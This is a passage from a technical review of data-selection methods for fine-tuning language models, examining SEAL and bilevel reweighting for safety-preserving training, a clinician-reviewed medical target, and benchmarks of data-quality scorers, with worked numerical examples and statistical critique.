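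|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.33 | +0.233 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.33 | +0.133 | 0.37 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.33 | −0.367 | 0.22 |

Repeating the step with the same losses gives weights of 0.47, 0.37 and 0.16. If the losses never changed, A would eventually receive nearly all the weight.

The target does not appear in this update and affects the weights only by changing the model, which changes the losses. The update therefore favours text that a model partly trained on the target can predict easily, much as a perplexity filter would. The fluent sentence that names Dar es Salaam as Tanzania's capital could gain weight this way.

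SEAL has a fuller version that corrects for how easy an example is. It trains a second model on the weighted pool alone and subtracts that model's loss on each example from the first model's loss. Suppose the second model's losses are 0.1, 0.5 and 2.3. The differences are then 0.1, 0 and −0.3, and the new weights are 0.31, 0.33 and 0.36. C now gains weight, even though it is the hardest example, because training on the target made it easier.

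The second model takes extra memory, so Shen and colleagues used the shortcut in their experiments, as did the two later studies discussed below. They justify it by assuming that a large enough model could fit every pool example almost perfectly, which would make the correction disappear.

### SEAL and the safety version

Shen and colleagues wanted to fine-tune a model that already refuses harmful requests without weakening its refusals. They used a safe target to learn a weight for each example, then fine-tuned the original model on the highest-weighted examples.

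Shen and colleagues' test pool, RedOrca, combines 90,000 examples from SlimOrca, a general instruction dataset, with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones from Anthropic's red-teaming data, in which people tried to get harmful answers from a model. The target was another 112,000 SlimOrca examples. They kept 80% of the pool and compared training on that subset with training on the whole pool. On harmful requests from the HEx-PHI test, GPT-4 preferred the SEAL-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 69.3% of comparisons, versus 56.3% for a random 80% and 54.0% for DSIR. These win rates don't measure how often either model complied with the harmful requests.

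Adding trusted safety examples worked about as well as removing bad ones. Adding 2–3% safety examples without filtering gave a win rate of 64.5% on Llama. On Merlinite-7B, this simpler method slightly beat SEAL, 62.9% to 61.5%. Using both methods together gave the best result on each model.

Shen and colleagues also varied how much of the pool they kept. They used smaller models to learn the weights for Merlinite-7B. The table shows the gains in win rate over training on all of RedOrca.

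| Share kept | Chosen by | Gain in safety | Gain on SlimOrca requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Weights from Phi-3 | 19.1 | 5.8 |
| 80% | Weights from Pythia-2.8B | 15.7 | 4.8 |
| 80% | Chance | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 20% | Weights from Phi-3 | 14.2 | 3.3 |
| 20% | Weights from Pythia-2.8B | 14.5 | 4.7 |
| 20% | Chance | 15.2 | 2.9 |

Weights learned on one model were therefore useful for another. But a model trained on a random 20% of RedOrca was as safe as one trained on the selected 20%, even though the random subset contains about 4,400 potentially unsafe examples. Training on fewer examples also takes fewer steps, which probably preserved more of the model's existing refusals. A safety gain from selection is convincing only if it exceeds the gain from a random subset of the same size.

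The 80% setting also suited the experiment unusually well. Potentially unsafe examples made up 19.6% of the pool, so discarding 20% could remove nearly all of them. A developer with an unfamiliar dataset wouldn't know how much to discard.

The test may also have been easy because the target and the harmless part of the pool both came from SlimOrca, while the unsafe part came from elsewhere. A selector could do well by favouring SlimOrca's style, without distinguishing safe from unsafe content. A harder test would include harmful responses written in that style.

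When the pool was harmless, SEAL's selection made little difference. With Alpaca-cleaned as the target and OpenOrca as the pool, its win rate on HEx-PHI was 52.6%, slightly below the 53.5% for random selection.

### OpenOrca, BlueOrca and RedOrca as targets and pools

*A Unified Understanding of Offline Data Selection and Online Self-refining Generation* (Xiao and Chen, 2025) reversed those roles, using OpenOrca as the high-quality target and Alpaca-cleaned as the pool to improve. For safety, the pool was RedOrca, and the target was either BlueOrca, a set of safe examples drawn from SlimOrca, or a set of preference comparisons based on Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers.

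They also replace the dataset's responses to 10% of the requests in the pool with responses written by the model, which writes new ones every 500 steps. In a "dynamic" version for the safety task, the model rewrites the responses to the requests with the lowest weights.

The table shows average losses for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on held-out target data and on the selected pool data. Xiao and Chen treat lower losses as better. "Equal mix" means training on the target data and the whole pool with equal weight.

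| Method | OpenOrca target | Alpaca-cleaned pool | BlueOrca target | RedOrca pool | Preference target | RedOrca pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool only | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.27 | 0.71 | 2.07 |
| Equal mix | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 1.31 | 0.58 | 1.77 |
| Random choice | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.25 | 0.74 | 1.63 |
| DSIR | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.24 | 0.82 | 1.67 |
| LESS | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 1.75 |
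| Bilevel | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 1.25 | 0.53 | 1.72 |
| Bilevel, 10% rewritten | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 1.20 | 0.47 | 1.45 |
| Bilevel, 10% rewritten, dynamic | – | – | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.43 | 1.37 |

Bilevel selection had a lower loss than DSIR, LESS, random choice and equal mixing on all three targets. On the OpenOrca task it took 11.75 hours, compared with 28.75 for LESS and 10.53 for equal mixing. It had no such lead on the pool data, where LESS matched it on Alpaca-cleaned with Llama and did better with the smaller Pythia-1B, at 1.49 compared with 1.54. Xiao and Chen nevertheless write that bilevel selection consistently beats the other methods on both the target and pool data.

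The comparison on the targets is uneven because the bilevel method trains on target data while it learns the weights. Under Xiao and Chen's settings, the target counted for 90% of the training signal in the first epoch, 80% in the second and 70% in the third, before applying the learned weights. In the equal mix, it counted for 50%. The short running time suggests that they tested the model from this same run, whereas SEAL retrains a model on the selected examples. The lower target losses may reflect more training on the target rather than better selection from the pool. Mixing in the target at the same 90%, 80% and 70%, with equal weights for all pool examples, would separate the two explanations.

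Even a clean comparison of losses would measure only resemblance to OpenOrca's responses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated those responses, so a lower loss means that the model assigns more probability to answers like theirs, including any mistakes. Xiao and Chen also ran outside checks, which are better evidence of quality than the losses. The version with rewriting had the best accuracy on five question-answering tests and the highest win rate with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

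### What the RedOrca losses measure

Xiao and Chen take the falling loss on RedOrca as a sign that rewriting improved the data. They don't specify whether they computed the loss on the original or the rewritten responses, and a falling loss on either would not be good evidence of safety.

If the original responses were used, the model became better at predicting a dataset that includes potentially unsafe answers. The improvement might come from the harmless part of RedOrca, but a single average can't show whether it does.

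If the loss includes the rewritten responses, it partly measures how well the model predicts its own text. Suppose the average loss is 1.25, and the 10% of responses with the lowest weights average 2.9. If the program replaces those with model-written text that averages 0.6, the overall loss falls by 0.23, to 1.02, without any change in the model. That would match the drop in the BlueOrca experiment, although the averages of 2.9 and 0.6 are invented.

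The method can reinforce this self-agreement. When it generates several responses to one request, it weights them by their probability under the current model. Two responses with losses of 1.0 and 2.0 would get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, regardless of which is safer.

The target losses don't have this problem, since the target responses stay fixed. Rewriting lowered them too, and the dynamic version reduced the loss on BlueOrca from 0.85 to 0.82. But neither the main results nor the appendix on the experiments includes a harmfulness rate, so we don't know whether any of these models answered fewer harmful requests.

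The two RedOrca columns also can't be compared with each other. Training on the whole pool uses no target, yet its loss is 1.27 in one column and 2.07 in the other, so something besides the target must have changed between the experiments.

### What the theorems assume

Xiao and Chen call an example useful if some model can both fit it perfectly and minimise the loss on the target. They prove that bilevel selection removes useless examples and achieves a lower target loss than training on a fixed mix of the target and the whole pool.

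By this definition, the false sentence about Dar es Salaam is useful if the target contains nothing that conflicts with it. A model could repeat the error and still fit the target perfectly.

The proofs assume that the data is separable, meaning that one model can reach zero loss on every example in the pool, and another can on every example in the target. Zero loss on the pool is impossible if it contains two different responses to the same request, as each pair in the constructed set does. The probabilities of the two responses can't add up to more than 1, so their average loss is lowest when each gets 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.69. The trained models were also far from zero loss on the pool. Xiao and Chen acknowledge that their guarantees depend on separability.

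The theorem doesn't compare selection with the simplest alternative, training on the target alone, which would also reach zero loss on the target under the same assumption. It therefore shows that selection can avoid harm from bad pool data, but not that the selected data adds anything. Xiao and Chen conclude that bilevel selection beats direct mixing when the mixing ratio is poorly tuned.

### A target reviewed by clinicians

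Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) took much more care over the target in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*. They started with HealthCareMagic-100k, about 100,000 real exchanges between patients and doctors on a consultation website. When GPT-5.6 Sol graded the responses for harmfulness from 1 to 5, only 27.7% received a 1 or 2, the scores counted as safe. One doctor told a patient with a swollen neck after dental treatment to travel as planned, and prescribed specific doses of an antibiotic and painkillers without an examination.

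They divided the data into three parts with no questions in common:

- The target has 25,000 responses that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote to be safer. Five licensed clinicians then reviewed them in three rounds, without seeing the harmfulness scores. Responses that failed went back for revision, and the clinicians rewrote any that kept failing.
- The pool has 20,000 responses that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote but no clinician reviewed, plus 5,000 original responses with harmfulness scores of 4 or 5.
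- The other 50,000 original exchanges serve as unscreened medical training data.

Shi and colleagues also changed the selection method. With SEAL's method on the Orca data, 5% of the examples received 42% of the total weight. Most of the others had weights close to zero, so their order meant little, and a rule that keeps 80% of the pool puts its cut-off among them. The new method adds a penalty for uneven weights:

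$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is example $i$'s share of the total weight, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is lowest when all the weights are equal. With the penalty, the top 5% received 13% of the weight.

Each selection method then kept 20,000 of the 25,000 pool examples. The safe rate is the share of responses to PatientSafetyBench's 466 patient questions that GPT-4 scored 1 or 2 for harmfulness. The health score measures the quality of medical answers on HealthBench.

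| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B safe rate | Llama-3.1-8B health score | Qwen3-8B safe rate | Qwen3-8B health score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 57.3% | 15.1 | 79.8% | 30.8 |
| Random choice | 62.9% | 14.6 | 81.8% | 31.2 |
| DSIR | 62.7% | 17.0 | 81.3% | 32.4 |
| LESS | 63.1% | 16.5 | 82.0% | 31.3 |
| SEAL | 64.7% | 18.9 | 82.6% | 31.3 |
| SEAL with the penalty | 69.3% | 19.0 | 85.6% | 31.8 |

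DSIR and LESS were no safer than random choice, differing by only one or two questions. The method with the penalty was the safest, but its lead over SEAL on Qwen3 came from 14 questions, and all the results use a single random seed. GPT-4's safety labels agreed with clinicians' on 88.8% of a sample of 480 responses, so labeling errors could also affect gaps this small.

As with SEAL, the bad examples in the pool differed in style from the good ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten the target and 80% of the pool, while the 5,000 high-risk responses were in the doctors' original words. A selector could remove these responses by recognising unrevised text. The main results also omit the safe rate before fine-tuning, so readers can't tell whether any of these models kept its original level of safety.

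The mix of data had a larger effect than the selection method. In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues trained on the unscreened exchanges and a safety set, which consisted of the target and the selected pool examples. They varied the share of training examples drawn from the safety set.

| Share from the safety set | Llama-3.1-8B safe rate | Llama-3.1-8B health score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 19.9 |
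| 25% | 42.7% | 20.5 |
| 50% | 55.6% | 21.3 |
| 75% | 64.2% | 20.1 |
| 100% | 74.7% | 19.8 |

The safe rate rose by almost 37 points, while the health score stayed within 1.5 points. The best selection method in the first experiment beat random choice by only 6.4 points, so much of the rise may come from training directly on the clinician-reviewed responses. Training a model on those 25,000 responses alone would show how much the selected examples contribute.

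### Building a target

Someone has to judge whether a dataset is good enough to be the target. OpenOrca was chosen as the target for Alpaca-cleaned on the basis of its general reputation. SEAL also reversed the roles, using Alpaca-cleaned as the target for OpenOrca, which shows that calling a dataset "high-quality" does little to establish that it should be the target. Expert review is more reliable but slow. If each review took two minutes, three rounds on 25,000 responses would take 2,500 hours.

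These methods are meant for small trusted sets, but Shen et al. and Shi et al. both used targets as large as their pools, so their results don't show how well selection works with a few hundred examples. A small target can also miss rare topics. If 1% of users' requests concern medicines, a random target of 100 examples has a 37% chance of including none. With 500 examples, the chance falls below 1%. For rare but serious topics, setting a minimum number of examples for each is better than relying on random sampling.

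The target should also differ from the test set in more than wording. Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the target responses to avoid the same five categories of risk that PatientSafetyBench tests. Even without shared questions, the target was tailored to the test, so the safe rates may not carry over to other risks. A second test written by people who haven't seen the target would help. SEAL's safety results are stronger in this respect because its target came from SlimOrca and its harmful test requests did not.

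Finally, a target that covers both quality and safety needs a rule for trading one against the other. Chen and colleagues add two losses, one for the new task and one for keeping the model's earlier abilities. The same form works for quality and safety:

$$L_{\text{val}} = L_{\text{quality}} + \lambda L_{\text{safety}}$$

Suppose training on example A lowers the quality loss by 0.10 but raises the safety loss by 0.04, while example B lowers them by 0.05 and 0.01. With $\lambda = 1$, both lower the total by 0.06. With $\lambda = 0.5$, A is better (0.08 against 0.055), and with $\lambda = 2$, B is better (0.07 against 0.02). The data can't determine the right $\lambda$, so developers have to decide how much quality they would give up for safety, and they should report the two results separately so that others can judge the choice.

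### When the target is narrow or wrong

A simple calculation shows how an error in the target spreads to the selection. Suppose that one parameter controls how a model answers the question about Tanzania's capital, and the model currently gives Dodoma a probability of 20% and Dar es Salaam 80%. The gradient of the loss is −0.8 for an example that answers Dodoma and 0.2 for one that answers Dar es Salaam. Multiplying each example's gradient by the target's gives these scores:

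| Target's answer | Score for "Dodoma" | Score for "Dar es Salaam" |
|---|---|---|
| Dodoma | 0.64 | −0.16 |
| Dar es Salaam | −0.16 | 0.04 |
| No question about Tanzania | 0 | 0 |

The example that agrees with the target scores higher, even if the target is wrong. If the target has no relevant question, the score can't show which answer is correct, so the ranking would depend on length, style or other features.

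A few mistakes in the target do less damage. If one in ten of its answers to this question is wrong, its gradient is −0.70 instead of −0.80, and the correct example still scores higher. The scores reverse only when more than 80% of the target's answers are wrong, making the target less accurate than the model. Systematic errors are therefore more dangerous than occasional ones. They can occur when one language model wrote the whole target and repeated the same error throughout.

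A narrow target can also reward the wrong feature of a good response. If a safety target contained only refusals, a refusal to answer a harmless question, such as what to pack for a day's walk, would match it well. The target should therefore include helpful answers to harmless requests, especially ones that resemble harmful requests. Shi and colleagues tried to avoid this by requiring their rewritten responses to be useful as well as safe.

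One safeguard that takes little extra work is to repeat the selection with a random sample of the pool as the target. If the model trained on that selection does just as well, the gain didn't come from the trusted examples.

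## Testing whether quality scores predict training results

Quality scores are meant to let people judge data without training a model on it, so researchers test the scores by training models and comparing the results. One test is to score several datasets, train a model on each and check whether the datasets with better scores produced better models. Someone choosing between datasets needs this test. Someone trimming a single dataset needs a different one, which compares a model trained on the highest-scoring examples with a model trained on a random sample of the same size from the same pool.

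### What each test can miss

For the first test, let $q_i$ be the score of dataset $i$ and $s_i$ the test result of the model trained on it. Pearson's correlation is:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (q_i - \bar q)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (q_i - \bar q)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}}$$

Pearson's correlation equals 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and about 0 if there is no linear trend. Unlike Spearman's rank correlation, it also depends on how far apart the datasets' results are.

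Quality scores can correlate strongly with training results and still lead to a poor choice of dataset. Suppose models trained on five datasets get test results of 30, 31, 32, 50 and 60, and a scorer rates the datasets 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4. The Pearson correlation is 0.80, but the top-rated dataset gives a result 10 points below the best. A correlation across datasets also doesn't show that the scorer can find the good examples within any one of them.

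The second test covers only the top of the ranking, at one cut-off, in one pool. For example, a scorer that finds the worst tenth of a dataset but can't tell the rest apart would barely beat a random choice when researchers keep only the top tenth. If the selected examples are longer than the random ones, the scorer may also appear better only because its model trained on more text. A single random sample can be unusually good or bad, so it is better to compare against several.

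### The quality track of DataPrep-Bench

DataPrep-Bench applies the first test to 18 scorers. For each of six domains, Liang and colleagues assembled a pool of public datasets from inside and outside the domain: 14 for general text, 10 for maths, nine for science, and eight each for medicine, finance and law. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on the datasets, tested the models in the domain, and correlated the results with each scorer's ratings. For scorers that rate one example at a time, they averaged the ratings across each dataset.

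Several of the scorers are familiar from earlier sections, including perplexity, Superfiltering, Deita-Quality and the Vendi score. The others are:

- QuRating, a trained model that rates text separately for writing style, required expertise, facts and trivia, and educational value.
- FineWeb-Edu and PairQual, cheaper models that rate educational value and general quality.
- Deita-Complexity, which rates how complex a request is.
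- MTLD and HD-D, which measure how varied the vocabulary is.
- Task2Vec, which summarises a dataset by how a model's parameters respond to it.

### The Distributional Alignment Score

The eighteenth scorer is Liang and colleagues' own. Their Distributional Alignment Score (DAS) measures how close a dataset is to the domain's proxy set. To compute it, a program draws 5,000 examples at random from each and uses a text encoder to turn every example into a list of 4,096 numbers. It then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two collections of points:

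$$\text{MMD}^2(A,B) = K(A,A) + K(B,B) - 2K(A,B), \qquad K(X,Y) = \frac{1}{|X|\,|Y|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{y \in Y} \kappa(x,y)$$

$$\kappa(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \text{DAS} = -\text{MMD}$$

$A$ is the candidate's collection of points, $B$ is the proxy's, and $\kappa$ is a similarity that equals 1 for identical points and approaches 0 for distant ones. $K(X,Y)$ is the average similarity over all pairs with one point from $X$ and one from $Y$. $\sigma$, which Liang and colleagues fix at 1, controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The first two terms are the average similarities within each collection, and the third subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If the two collections are the same, the terms cancel and the distance is 0.

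Suppose the encoder maps each text to a single number and the proxy has two texts, at 0 and 1. The average similarity within the proxy, including each text's similarity to itself, is $(1 + 1 + 0.607 + 0.607)/4 = 0.803$. Each candidate below also has two texts one unit apart, so it has the same average internal similarity.

| Candidate | Similarity within each set | Similarity to proxy | MMD² | DAS |
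|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts at 0 and 1 | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0 | 0 |
| Texts at 1 and 2 | 0.803 | 0.587 | 0.432 | −0.66 |
| Texts at 2 and 3 | 0.803 | 0.222 | 1.162 | −1.08 |

The score doesn't depend directly on the size of a dataset. A set of 10,000 examples and one of 500,000 can score the same, although at a fixed number of epochs the second gives the model fifty times as many updates. The score is also a weak check on correctness. Replacing "Dodoma" with "Dar es Salaam" in a dataset of geography answers would probably change the encoded texts very little.

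Liang and colleagues motivate the score with a theorem from domain adaptation, the study of models trained on one kind of data and used on another. The theorem bounds a model's error on the target data by the sum of its error on the training data, the MMD, and other terms, including the lowest combined error that any single model could reach on both kinds of data. If a dataset's answers are wrong, this combined error can be large even when the MMD is small, so the theorem doesn't justify relying on the MMD alone.

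### The correlations and the role of chance

The table shows the size of each scorer's correlation with training results, averaged over the three base models. It omits the direction, which Liang and colleagues mark by colour rather than in the printed number. A large value therefore shows a strong relation, but higher-scoring data may have trained better or worse models.

| Scorer | General | Maths | Science | Medicine | Finance | Law |
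|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| QuRating, expertise | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| QuRating, writing style | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| QuRating, facts and trivia | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| QuRating, educational value | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Reward model | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
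| Deita-Quality | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Superfiltering | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Perplexity | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| PairQual | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Vendi, BERT encoder | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Vendi, SimCSE encoder | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
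| MTLD | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| HD-D | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Distinct n-grams | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Task2Vec | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Deita-Complexity | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

DAS has the strongest correlation in general text, maths and medicine, and ties with QuRating's expertise rating in science. Liang and colleagues conclude that it is the most reliable scorer overall. Superfiltering has the strongest correlation in finance, at 0.67, which is close to DAS's 0.68 in general text.

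With so few datasets, large correlations can easily arise by chance. Even if a score has no relation to training results, its correlation with them will exceed the following sizes one time in twenty, the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.05).

| Datasets in the pool | Size needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.71 |
| 9 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 14 | 0.53 |

Before averaging, DAS has 18 correlations, one for each combination of domain and base model. Eleven pass the threshold, including all nine in general text, maths and medicine. That is far more than expected by chance, but the individual values are imprecise. For example, the correlation in medicine on Qwen2.5 is 0.73. With only eight datasets, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.95, so the true correlation could be anywhere from very weak to nearly perfect.

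The 18 scorers have 324 correlations in total. About 40 reach the threshold, compared with about 16 expected by chance. In finance and law, however, seven of 108 reach it, compared with about five expected by chance. The scorers that appear best in those two domains, including Superfiltering, may therefore rank highly by chance.

The averages also show that a score's correlation can change sign between base models. In finance, DAS's three correlations have sizes of 0.18, 0.57 and 0.14, which can average 0.18 only if the one on Qwen2.5 has the opposite sign from the other two. So on at least one base model, the datasets closest to the finance proxy tended to produce worse models.

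### Other explanations for the lead of DAS

Liang and colleagues built both the benchmark and the scorer that performed best on it. They also chose the candidate datasets, the proxies and the encoder, so a test by another group on new datasets would be stronger evidence.

The comparison also gives DAS information that the other methods lack, because it is the only one of the 18 that uses a proxy set for the domain. A reward model gives a chat dataset the same score whether the target is maths or law, so it can't do well in every domain if the domains need different data. Liang and colleagues left out LESS, which matches gradients to a target, partly because it requires a known target task. A proxy set could have served as the target, as it does for DAS. DSIR, which matches word counts to a target, would have been easier to include.

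An even simpler alternative would give every dataset from the domain a 1 and every other dataset a 0. In medicine, finance and law, only one of the eight datasets comes from the domain, and a single unusual point can produce a high correlation. Suppose seven general datasets have DAS values of −0.53, −0.52, −0.51, −0.50, −0.49, −0.48 and −0.47, and training on them gives test scores of 42, 40, 41, 42, 41, 40 and 42. The correlation among them is exactly 0. Adding one medical dataset with a DAS of −0.20 and a test score of 50 raises it to 0.95, even though DAS only separates the medical dataset from the rest and can't rank the others. Recomputing the correlation with each dataset left out in turn would reveal this.

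DAS did very well in medicine, which has the same imbalance as finance and law. This counts against Liang and colleagues' suggestion that the imbalance caused DAS's weak results in finance and law. Their other suggestion, that general-purpose encoders miss professional conventions, could still be right.

A further problem is that DAS's correlation of 0.86 in maths may partly reflect the results of earlier training runs. DAS needs no training run of its own, but in maths it measures closeness to a proxy dataset, ODA-Math-460k, which Gao and colleagues built from sources near the top of the OpenDataArena leaderboard. That leaderboard is based on hundreds of training runs and shares four maths tests with DataPrep-Bench.

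The proxy also overlaps with the candidates, although Liang and colleagues require the two to be separate. Of the proxy's 459,600 problems, 19.1% come from ScaleQuest and 1.7% from OpenR1-Math-220k, two of the three maths datasets in the pool. Gao and colleagues had a different model write new solutions, so the shared text is mostly in the requests.

Exact copies probably had little effect. A sample of 5,000 examples from the proxy would contain about 955 ScaleQuest problems. ScaleQuest has about a million examples, so a sample of 5,000 from ScaleQuest would include only about five of those 955. Shared style could matter more, because a fifth of the proxy's problems resemble two of the candidates. Removing those problems and recomputing the scores would be an easy way to check whether it does.

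DAS may not offer the best trade-off between speed and accuracy. Liang and colleagues call it "the fastest option that actually works", at 306 seconds per dataset. But the reward model took 110 seconds and came fairly close to DAS in general text and maths, while QuRating's four ratings took 85 seconds together and matched DAS in science.

### Perplexity in a larger experiment

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) tested perplexity on a much larger scale in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality*. They fine-tuned more than 1,000 models, using a range of base models and datasets, and found that perplexity consistently predicted how well the training worked. Base models tended to improve more when trained on data to which they already assigned high probability. Perplexity was often a better predictor of the gains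 than the similarity between the training data and the test.

This seems to conflict with DataPrep-Bench, where similarity to a proxy usually did better than perplexity. Only one of perplexity's 18 correlations there, the 0.71 for Qwen2.5 in maths, passes the significance threshold. But perplexity's average correlation was at least 0.45 in absolute value in every domain except law, and within each domain the correlations had the same sign for every base model. With eight or ten datasets, a moderate correlation like this could be real and still often miss the threshold.

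The studies also measured perplexity and similarity differently. Harada and colleagues used the perplexity of the data under the model they were about to train. DataPrep-Bench used a single fixed model, which gives a dataset the same perplexity whichever base model is trained on it, so the score can't capture how well the data suits that base model. Some studies measured similarity to a test, while others measured similarity to a proxy.

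The thousand models in the larger study share a much smaller number of datasets and base models, so their results are not independent. The pattern across datasets also doesn't mean that keeping the lowest-perplexity examples within a dataset is a good idea.

### Response length and the teacher model

DataPrep-Bench doesn't include the simplest scorer, response length, which was the strongest predictor in OpenDataArena. There, Cai and colleagues computed rank correlations between dozens of dataset properties and training results. These are some of the largest and most surprising correlations.

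| Property | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 0.81 | −0.29 |
| Predicted need for step-by-step thinking, judged from the request | −0.69 | 0.54 |

Across all domains combined, response length had a correlation of 0.40. Cai and colleagues take the maths result as evidence that detailed reasoning teaches a model more than a short answer. They suggest that code is different because good programs are concise. However, the code correlation is fairly weak. With 40 datasets, chance alone would produce a correlation stronger than 0.31, in either direction, one time in twenty.

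Length may also be a proxy for another factor, such as which model wrote the responses (the "teacher"). Many older datasets have short answers from older models. Newer ones often have very long solutions from models trained to reason step by step, which also solve more problems. The invented datasets below show how this can produce a misleading correlation.

| Teacher | Average response length in tokens | Test score after training |
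|---|---|---|
| Older model | 300 | 42 |
| Older model | 400 | 41 |
| Older model | 500 | 40 |
| Reasoning model | 6,000 | 62 |
| Reasoning model | 8,000 | 61 |
| Reasoning model | 10,000 | 60 |

For each teacher, longer responses go with lower scores, but across all six datasets the rank correlation between length and score is +0.54. Someone who lengthened responses because of this positive correlation would get worse results.

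Real datasets offer weak evidence of the same pattern. Gao and colleagues compared three large maths datasets with long solutions. The solutions were shortest in AM-Thinking, longer in ODA-Math-460k and by far the longest in OpenThoughts3. The datasets' average scores on Qwen2.5 were 62.8, 64.1 and 57.0 respectively, so the one with the longest solutions scored worst. Three datasets are too few to establish a trend, and their problems also differ.

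Length may still have its own effect, since judges preferred the model trained on Alpaca's longest responses even though all of Alpaca's responses came from one teacher. To separate the effect of length from that of the teacher, researchers could have one model answer the same requests at two lengths, check that both sets of answers are equally correct, and train a separate model on each set.

In maths, the clarity of the request had a correlation of −0.51 with training results in *OpenDataArena*, so datasets with clearer requests tended to produce worse models. A low clarity score may be a sign of difficulty, since hard contest problems can look less clear to a judge model than simple exercises do. The correlation therefore doesn't show that confusing questions help. When Gao and colleagues filtered a set of very hard problems to remove proofs and badly posed questions, the average score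 of a model trained on 20,000 of them rose from 65.1 to 66.4. This is weak evidence that clearer questions help, because the gain is small and the filter also removed proofs.

### Comparing selected examples with a random choice

Gao and colleagues also ran the second test. They used five methods to select 100,000 maths problems from the same pool, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each selection, and compared the results with those from a random selection of the same size.

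| Selection method | Average of all four tests | AIME 2024 | Average of Omni-MATH, OlympiadBench and AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.2 | 31.7 | 39.1 |
| Variety of topics | 38.4 | 40.0 | 37.9 |
| Deita-Complexity | 39.2 | 40.0 | 39.0 |
| Probability of the answer given the request | 31.9 | 26.7 | 33.7 |
| Predicted need for step-by-step thinking | 24.0 | 15.0 | 27.0 |
| Problems that Qwen3-8B failed four times | 44.7 | 50.0 | 43.0 |

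Two methods did worse than random selection. One was the predicted need for thinking, which also had a strong negative correlation with maths results across datasets, so the results of the two tests are consistent for this method. Variety and complexity appear to do slightly better than random selection, but only because of AIME 2024, a contest with 30 questions. Neither did better than random selection on the other three benchmarks.

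Choosing problems that a model repeatedly fails clearly worked best. It is also the only one of these methods that checks a model's attempts against an answer key. Gao and colleagues used a language model to extract the answers from existing solutions, so the key could contain wrong answers that made easy problems look hard. For their full dataset, they therefore also removed problems that a stronger model couldn't solve in five attempts. Most fine-tuning data has no answer key, so this method can't be used outside fields like maths and programming.

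Hamish Ivison and colleagues (2025) ran the second test on a much larger scale in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*. They selected up to 2.5 million examples from pools of up to 5.8 million and tested the trained models on seven tasks. Many published methods did worse than random selection and used more computation. Some performed worse when the pool was larger.

One possible reason is that a larger pool contains more faulty examples that score well. Suppose one example in a thousand has a fault that gives it a top score. A pool of 100,000 contains 100 of these, which make up 1% of a selection of 10,000. A pool of 5.8 million contains 5,800, which make up 58% of a selection of the same size. Papers that test a scorer only on a small pool such as Alpaca would miss this problem.

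The method that did best in their experiments compares each example's internal representation in a language model with those of examples from the target task. DAS makes a broadly similar comparison at the level of datasets. The leading methods in both studies therefore used information about the target, which most scorers don't.

### Whether correct answers train better models

A scorer that measured correctness perfectly might still fail these tests if correct answers make little difference to training. Correct answers made some difference in an experiment by Gao and colleagues, who fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 100,000 maths problems, once with solutions whose final answers a verifier model had checked against a reference and once with unchecked solutions.

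| Training solutions | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Omni-MATH | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | 91.7 | 90.2 | 55.8 | 62.2 | 75.0 |
| Checked | 91.8 | 92.6 | 57.5 | 66.0 | 77.0 |

Checking the solutions raised every score, with the largest gains on the harder tests. Gao and colleagues don't report what share of the unchecked solutions were wrong, so we can't tell how much each wrong solution lowered the scores. They also don't report repeated training runs, which are needed to judge whether a two-point difference is due to chance.

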